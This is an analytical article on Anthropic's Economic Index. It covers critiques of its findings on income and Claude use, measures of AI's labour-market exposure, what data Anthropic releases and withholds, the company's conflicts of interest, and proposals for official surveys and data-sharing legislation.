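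In June 2026, Anthropic looked for a link between value and computing effort, measured in tokens. It found that work conversations matched to better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens. Marketing managers, for instance, earn roughly twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A short answer about a drug interaction can matter a lot, so token use is a poor measure of what any single conversation is worth.

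### Does national income explain the use of Claude?

Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project has challenged one of the Index's best-known results. In January 2026, Anthropic repeated its finding that 1% more GDP per person goes with about 0.7% more Claude use per person, and called uneven adoption worldwide "well-explained by GDP per capita". The finding rests on a straight line fitted to logarithms:

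ln(use per person) = *a* + *β* × ln(GDP per person)

Here *β* is the percentage by which use rises when GDP per person rises by 1%, and *a* sets the height of the line. Anthropic fitted one line to all countries. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) used Anthropic's published data but let the slope differ between three equal-sized groups of countries.

| Countries | Number | Slope (*β*) |
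|---|---|---|
| Low income | 38 | 0.76 |
| Middle income | 38 | 0.44 |
| High income | 38 | 0.63 |
| All, with a single slope | 114 | 0.69 |

Strauss also questioned the precision of the estimate. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.61 to 0.77. Strauss used partial pooling, which estimates a slope for each group but pulls the estimates towards a common average, and got an interval of 0.33 to 0.74, about two and a half times as wide. Strauss concluded from these results that middle-income countries are "adopting AI beyond what their income predicts". Brazil, Mexico, Thailand and Malaysia could therefore raise their use through education, digital infrastructure and English teaching without waiting to become richer.

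The differences between the groups are a useful correction to a single worldwide slope, but they don't show that the middle group is ahead. A slope describes how use changes from poorer to richer countries within a group, not whether the group as a whole uses more or less than expected. Strauss's middle group runs from South Africa, with a GDP of $9,273 per working-age person, to Poland, with $38,209, about four times as much. With a slope of 0.69, Poland would use Claude about 2.7 times as much per person as South Africa. With a slope of 0.44, the ratio would be about 1.9. The smaller ratio could arise because South Africa uses Claude more than its income predicts, because Poland uses it less, or both. Showing that the group is ahead would require comparing each country's actual use with the prediction from the worldwide line and finding that the average gap is positive.

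Anthropic's interval describes the uncertainty about one average slope, assuming that all countries share it. Strauss's interval allows slopes to vary, which is more realistic, but with only three groups it is hard to judge how much they vary. Anthropic's slope of 0.69 lies inside Strauss's wider interval. Strauss found some countries far from the line, such as Israel, which uses Claude about three times as much as its income predicts. Removing the outliers changed the worldwide slope by only about 5%.

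Strauss gives the middle group extra weight because much of the world's population lives in middle-income countries. But the grouping places India and Indonesia among the low-income countries, and China isn't in the data. Without those three, the middle group has far fewer people than the term "middle-income countries" suggests.

Strauss's criticism is stronger on living standards. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, had told the *Financial Times* that living standards could diverge if productivity gains appeared where adoption came early. Strauss points out that a comparison of income and use at one point in time can't show this, because it contains no estimate of Claude's effect on productivity. Appel and colleagues had put the same condition on their own warning about global inequality.

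### From use to jobs

Usage data alone can't establish how AI affects employment. In October 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracked how the mix of occupations in the United States had changed. They reasoned that if AI were restructuring the economy in any important way, that mix would shift. According to Anthropic's summary of their work, the changes so far had been unremarkable. Measures based on AI use also showed no relation to changes in employment.

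Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) introduced "observed exposure", a measure that combines what AI could do with what people already use Claude for. Fradkin and Benzell had called for this kind of comparison a year earlier. The measure starts from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. A task that meets this threshold counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmentation gets half. The researchers then average across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

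Workers in a hypothetical occupation might spend half their time on a task that Claude users fully automate, a fifth on a task that users only do alongside Claude, and the rest on tasks that do not appear in the data. The occupation's observed exposure would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60%.

Computer programmers had the highest exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers reached 67%. About 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and dishwashers, had an exposure of zero. Computing and mathematical occupations together had an exposure of 33%, although Eloundou and colleagues' ratings suggested that AI could help with 94% of the work. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, employment growth over ten years is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of exposure. Anthropic treats this as partial validation, but the support is weak because the projections are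 themselves forecasts and the relationship is slight.

To look for an effect on jobs, Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with zero exposure. The gap between the two groups had grown slightly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but by too little to distinguish from zero. Anthropic estimates that the method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would easily detect a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3% to 6%, but it would miss effects smaller than about one point and any rise that affected both groups equally.

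This test shares the weaknesses of the Index. An occupation whose workers rely on ChatGPT or Copilot can look unexposed in Claude's data, which would make the groups appear more alike than they are. In the June 2026 survey, Claude users' estimates of how much of their work AI could do were higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Anthropic attributed this partly to the survey's bias towards heavy users, but the users' experience with other companies' models may also contribute. Comparing only the most and least exposed groups reduces the problem, because people in the least exposed jobs, such as dishwashers, are unlikely to use any chatbot for their work. However, it compares office workers with people in very different jobs. The most exposed group earned 47% more on average, and the pandemic had affected the two groups' unemployment very differently.

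Anthropic found a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which they started new jobs in the most exposed occupations was on average 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations. Older workers showed no such fall. The result was only just statistically significant, and the survey can misrecord job changes. But the finding agrees with a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which used payroll records and found a 6–16% fall in employment among workers of the same age in exposed occupations. Neither result establishes that the young people affected are out of work. Anthropic notes that some may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to education.

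## Who should publish and control data on AI use?

### The case for publication by AI companies

Most of the Index's weaknesses come from covering only one company's users, but nobody outside Anthropic could have produced it. An employer can see how its own staff use Claude, while only Anthropic can compare use across employers, countries and private individuals.

Company records are also quick to analyse. Anthropic published its January 2026 report 56 days after the end of the week it sampled, and its March report 40 days after. Government surveys take much longer to change. The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same Americans for decades, will start interviewing a new cohort in 2027. In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, was still proposing AI questions for it in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts*.

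Usage records can also reveal changes within a job. If accountants hand half their routine work to AI while their number and pay stay the same, the change will appear in AI companies' records but not in employment statistics.

### What Anthropic releases and what it withholds

Anthropic puts the Index's data on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets. The March 2025 files in Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) include each task's share of conversations, its split between automation and augmentation, and code for replicating the report. According to the dataset's description, the data have a CC-BY licence, so anyone may reuse them, even commercially, if they credit Anthropic. The code has the similarly permissive MIT License.

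Later releases are more detailed. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026) describes the January 2026 files, in which each row holds one number, such as a task's share of conversations in France. For each task, the files also give the interaction patterns, the success rate and the estimated time with and without Claude.

| January 2026 files | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | Free and Pro accounts | A sample of direct API traffic |
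| Places | World, countries and regions within countries | World only |
| Tasks, interaction patterns, purpose, success | Counts and percentages | Counts and percentages |
| Cost and tokens | Not included | Only relative to the average |

Outsiders can use these files to recompute many of the published results, such as the specialisation index, which is a task's share of use in a country divided by the task's share worldwide. If translation made up 3% of conversations in one country and 1.5% worldwide, its index would be 2. Strauss used the open data to re-estimate the link between income and Claude use, and the Budget Lab at Yale compared measures of AI use with employment. Programmers have also built tools on the data, such as *aieconindex*, a package for the statistics language R.

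In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also released a connector that lets people ask Claude about the Index. Anyone who relies on it is using Claude to interpret figures that Claude helped produce, although the full datasets remain free to download.

Anthropic doesn't release the conversations, the identities of its business customers or its total traffic. The counts in the files come from a sample, and nobody can scale them up without knowing what fraction of traffic Anthropic sampled. Outsiders can work out how much one kind of API task costs relative to another, but not what either costs in dollars. The API files also have no breakdown by place, so they can't show whether firms in poorer countries automate more than firms in richer ones.

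These omissions protect users and trade secrets, but they mean outsiders have to trust the labelling. Outsiders can recalculate a percentage from the counts, but can't check whether a conversation labelled "directive" was one. Readers know that the labelling model affected the August 2025 automation figures only because Appel and colleagues chose to report it.

### Anthropic's support for outside research

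In June 2025, Anthropic (2025) launched the Economic Futures Program to fund outside research on AI's economic effects and to gather policy proposals. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in API credits, and Anthropic asked recipients to share findings within six months. The programme page lists these sums but no recipients. Anthropic also arranged symposia with Georgetown University in Washington and the London School of Economics. When it extended the programme to the UK and Europe, it said it would provide more detailed data on AI use there. In a separate partnership, Anthropic gave economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to Claude and training in using it for research.

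Anthropic also has outside advisers. In 2025, it appointed ten economic thinkers, including Tyler Cowen and Oeindrila Dube, to an Economic Advisory Council, Verdict reported. Another member, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, described the role as giving research guidance and feedback on Anthropic's assessments (Hendrick, 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, will also advise on the research. He has joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic says can appoint members of the company's board.

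In the summer of 2026, Anthropic committed $200 million to a successor, the Economic Futures Research Fund. Most projects will receive $5–30 million, and the money is enough for about 7 to 40 projects of that size. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) explains that the company expects large projects to have more impact and had found many small grants hard to manage. The fund accepts applications only from institutions and won't directly finance anything under $1 million. A doctoral student who could have applied for a grant in 2025 to test the Index's figures can't apply to the new fund.

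The first programme mainly funded studies of AI's effects, while the new fund concentrates on remedies such as retraining, income support and public jobs. Many of these remedies come from Anthropic's own policy proposals.

### The case against relying on Anthropic

Anthropic decides what the Index measures, which categories it uses and when it appears, and nothing obliges the company to continue. The choice of measure alone can change what readers conclude. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on AI economics, criticised OpenAI for measuring the move to coding agents in tokens. Agents use more tokens per request, so rapid growth in tokens doesn't prove that people are getting more work done. A company could therefore exaggerate the importance of its newest product even if all the numbers it published were accurate.

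Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the results, though it isn't obvious which way this would bias them. Evidence of large productivity gains helps sell Claude to employers. Evidence that few people have lost their jobs makes employers more comfortable and regulation less urgent. But evidence of disruption suggests the technology is powerful, which may attract investors.

The company's political stake grew in June 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework for the United States. It proposes responses to three levels of unemployment:

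- **About 5%:** investment accounts for every American, wage insurance and grants for training.
- **About 10%:** longer unemployment insurance and support for the industries hit hardest.
- **Unprecedented levels:** new taxes to replace lost incomes, and perhaps a basic income.

Anthropic suggests that the investment accounts could hold shares in AI companies. This could cost Anthropic money if the companies gave those shares away, or create new buyers for its stock if they sold them. The Windfall Trust argued that sharing equity with the public when Anthropic sells shares on the stock market would show whether the framework is a credible commitment or "cheap talk", and noted that Anthropic hasn't promised to do so.

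In September 2026, the economists behind the Index also published Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which models three scenarios for the US economy in 2030. AI raises GDP by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the substantial one and 32.4% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' pay falls by more than 10%, and workers' share of national income drops from about 60% to 45%. Anthropic says the model will inform the research it funds and the policies it proposes. The company measures AI use, models the consequences, recommends policies and pays for trials of them, so a mistaken assumption could pass from one stage to the next without an outsider having to approve it.

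Outside review provides some protection. Eighteen economists commented on a draft of the technical report, and Anthropic published the objections it hadn't resolved. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. But advisers don't always remain outsiders, as Korinek joined the advisory council to give feedback on such work and then helped to build the model.

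The harshest criticism concerns a related project, an April 2026 paper based on interviews with 81,000 Claude users. The blog post *Anthropic Says Claude Scores Itself Best Claude* (flyingpenguin, 2026) objects that Claude conducted the interviews, inferred people's occupations and scored how much more productive they felt. When the first seven-point productivity scale produced almost only sixes and sevens, the researchers redefined it so that 2 meant no change and 5 meant "substantially more productive". According to the blogger, only Anthropic insiders reviewed the paper, although four outside labour scholars had commented on the team's study of jobs a month earlier.

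The blogger suspected that Anthropic had dropped one of those scholars, Anders Humlum, because his Danish research found no significant effect of AI on earnings or hours. This suspicion is unconvincing because Anthropic's own study in March had found no clear effect on unemployment either. The blogger acknowledged that the paper's caveats cover most of the weaknesses. The point about Claude's role does apply to the Index, where Claude labels conversations with Claude and judges its own success. Anthropic has published small human checks of these labels, but outsiders can't repeat them on the same conversations.

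Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's economists can contradict their employer. In May 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact from AI on the US labour market and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained…*, described the two positions as in sharp tension, though both men consider young workers in exposed jobs the most vulnerable.

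McCrory's essay is more independent than a company spokesman's would be, but reassurance about jobs may also be good for business. Publishing a finding that damaged the product's reputation, such as that regular users of Claude lose skills, would be a harder test of independence. The Index does include some unflattering results, such as Claude's 49% success rate on API records.

The pressure may be greater at OpenAI. In late 2025, *WIRED* reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing economic research with negative findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had concluded that high-quality research was difficult to publish there and that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. OpenAI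 responded that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research, as summarised in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. It has since published detailed studies of ChatGPT and Codex use, but these don't settle whether it holds back unwelcome findings. Cunningham, now at the AI evaluator METR, was among the economists who commented on Anthropic's scenarios.

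Anthropic accepts part of the case against relying on its data. In its framework, Anthropic says data from one company "cannot tell the whole story" and asks for more money for statistical agencies. It also calls for reporting requirements on AI companies, including itself.

### What official surveys can add

Government statisticians don't sell AI, and their surveys include people who don't use it. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers firms in every industry and all AI products, so unlike one company's logs, it can be used to calculate an adoption rate, which was 9.7% in August 2025.

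The main proposal for workers is to add questions to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households a month and supplies the official unemployment rate. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests three monthly questions: whether people used generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provided it. Respondents already report their jobs and hours, so researchers could compare AI users with non-users directly. Researchers now often have to infer a person's exposure to AI from their occupation. The think tank also proposes an annual supplement with questions on how many more hours users would need without AI and why non-users don't use it.

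In spring 2026, nine senators led by Mark Warner and Josh Hawley urged the government to make such changes, in a letter covered by FedScoop. A House bill, the AWARE Act, would require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to compile figures on AI use at work, according to Traders Union.

Surveys also have weaknesses. If the monthly survey reached 60,000 workers, an occupation employing one worker in a thousand would have about 60 respondents. If half of them used AI, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. The proposed supplement lists only nine kinds of task and "other", compared with nearly 20,000 task statements in O\*NET. Respondents must also remember what they did and guess how much time they saved. Usage logs record what people typed, down to the individual task, and can cover millions of conversations.

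The two sources are therefore more useful together. Nearly all US employers send quarterly wage records to state unemployment insurance agencies, but most states don't require them to include workers' occupations. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if states did require this, researchers could match those records to the Index's figures for each occupation and follow pay and hiring on a far larger scale. It would still be hard to show that AI caused any change, because firms may adopt AI while expanding or restructuring for other reasons.

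### Sharing company data with the government

*Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (December 2025) recommends that the US Department of Labor's planned AI Workforce Research Hub sign data-sharing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. The hub would link their anonymised usage data to figures on jobs and pay from payroll firms and hiring websites, alongside better federal surveys. A committee of independent economists, rather than the companies, would analyse the combined data and publish regular forecasts, but the companies would still have to agree to take part.

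Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced a bill with a similar aim on 30 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* would set up a voluntary system:

- **Submission:** AI providers and their large customers may send the Department of Labor aggregated data on use, broken down by broad task, place and age group.
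- **Delay:** the data must be at least 91 days old. A first submission also covers the previous two years.
- **Publication:** the department combines the submissions in a public database that doesn't attribute any figure to a company.
- **Abstention:** federal agencies may not draw an adverse inference against a company that stays out.
- **Enforcement:** the department may ask a court for an injunction, but only over a knowing and wilful misrepresentation.

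Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson support the bill, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, called it an important first step but said that "we cannot stop there".

The bill would address some objections to the Index. A public agency would hold the database and define its task categories, and data from several companies would reduce the dependence on Claude's users. Because the bill protects participants, companies may also share data they would otherwise keep secret.

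However, anonymity can make changes in the data hard to interpret. If one of two equally large AI companies had 40% of its use in programming and the other had 10%, the database would show 25%. If the second company then stopped submitting data, the figure would jump to 40% even though no user had changed their behaviour, and readers might not know why. The bill also calls for the distribution of use across tasks but doesn't explicitly require total volumes. Without those totals, the department couldn't give a large company more weight than a small one.

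The results would also come out later than the Index and be less detailed. When Anthropic published its January and March 2026 reports, their data would have been too recent to submit. The bill doesn't stop companies from publishing their own figures sooner, but anyone relying only on the public database would have to wait.

Companies would still prepare their own data, and the bill gives the department no power to audit the underlying records. Careless labelling wouldn't count as a knowing misrepresentation. A company with embarrassing figures could choose not to take part. Participants must also leave out anything their contracts treat as confidential, which could exclude much of large firms' AI use.

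Warner had earlier backed a compulsory approach. In November 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, new hires and other workforce effects (Axios, *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill*, 2025). That bill covers AI's effects on jobs rather than how people use AI, which is the subject of the Workforce Transparency Act. Neither bill would require AI companies to release usage data, although Anthropic's own framework calls for such a requirement.
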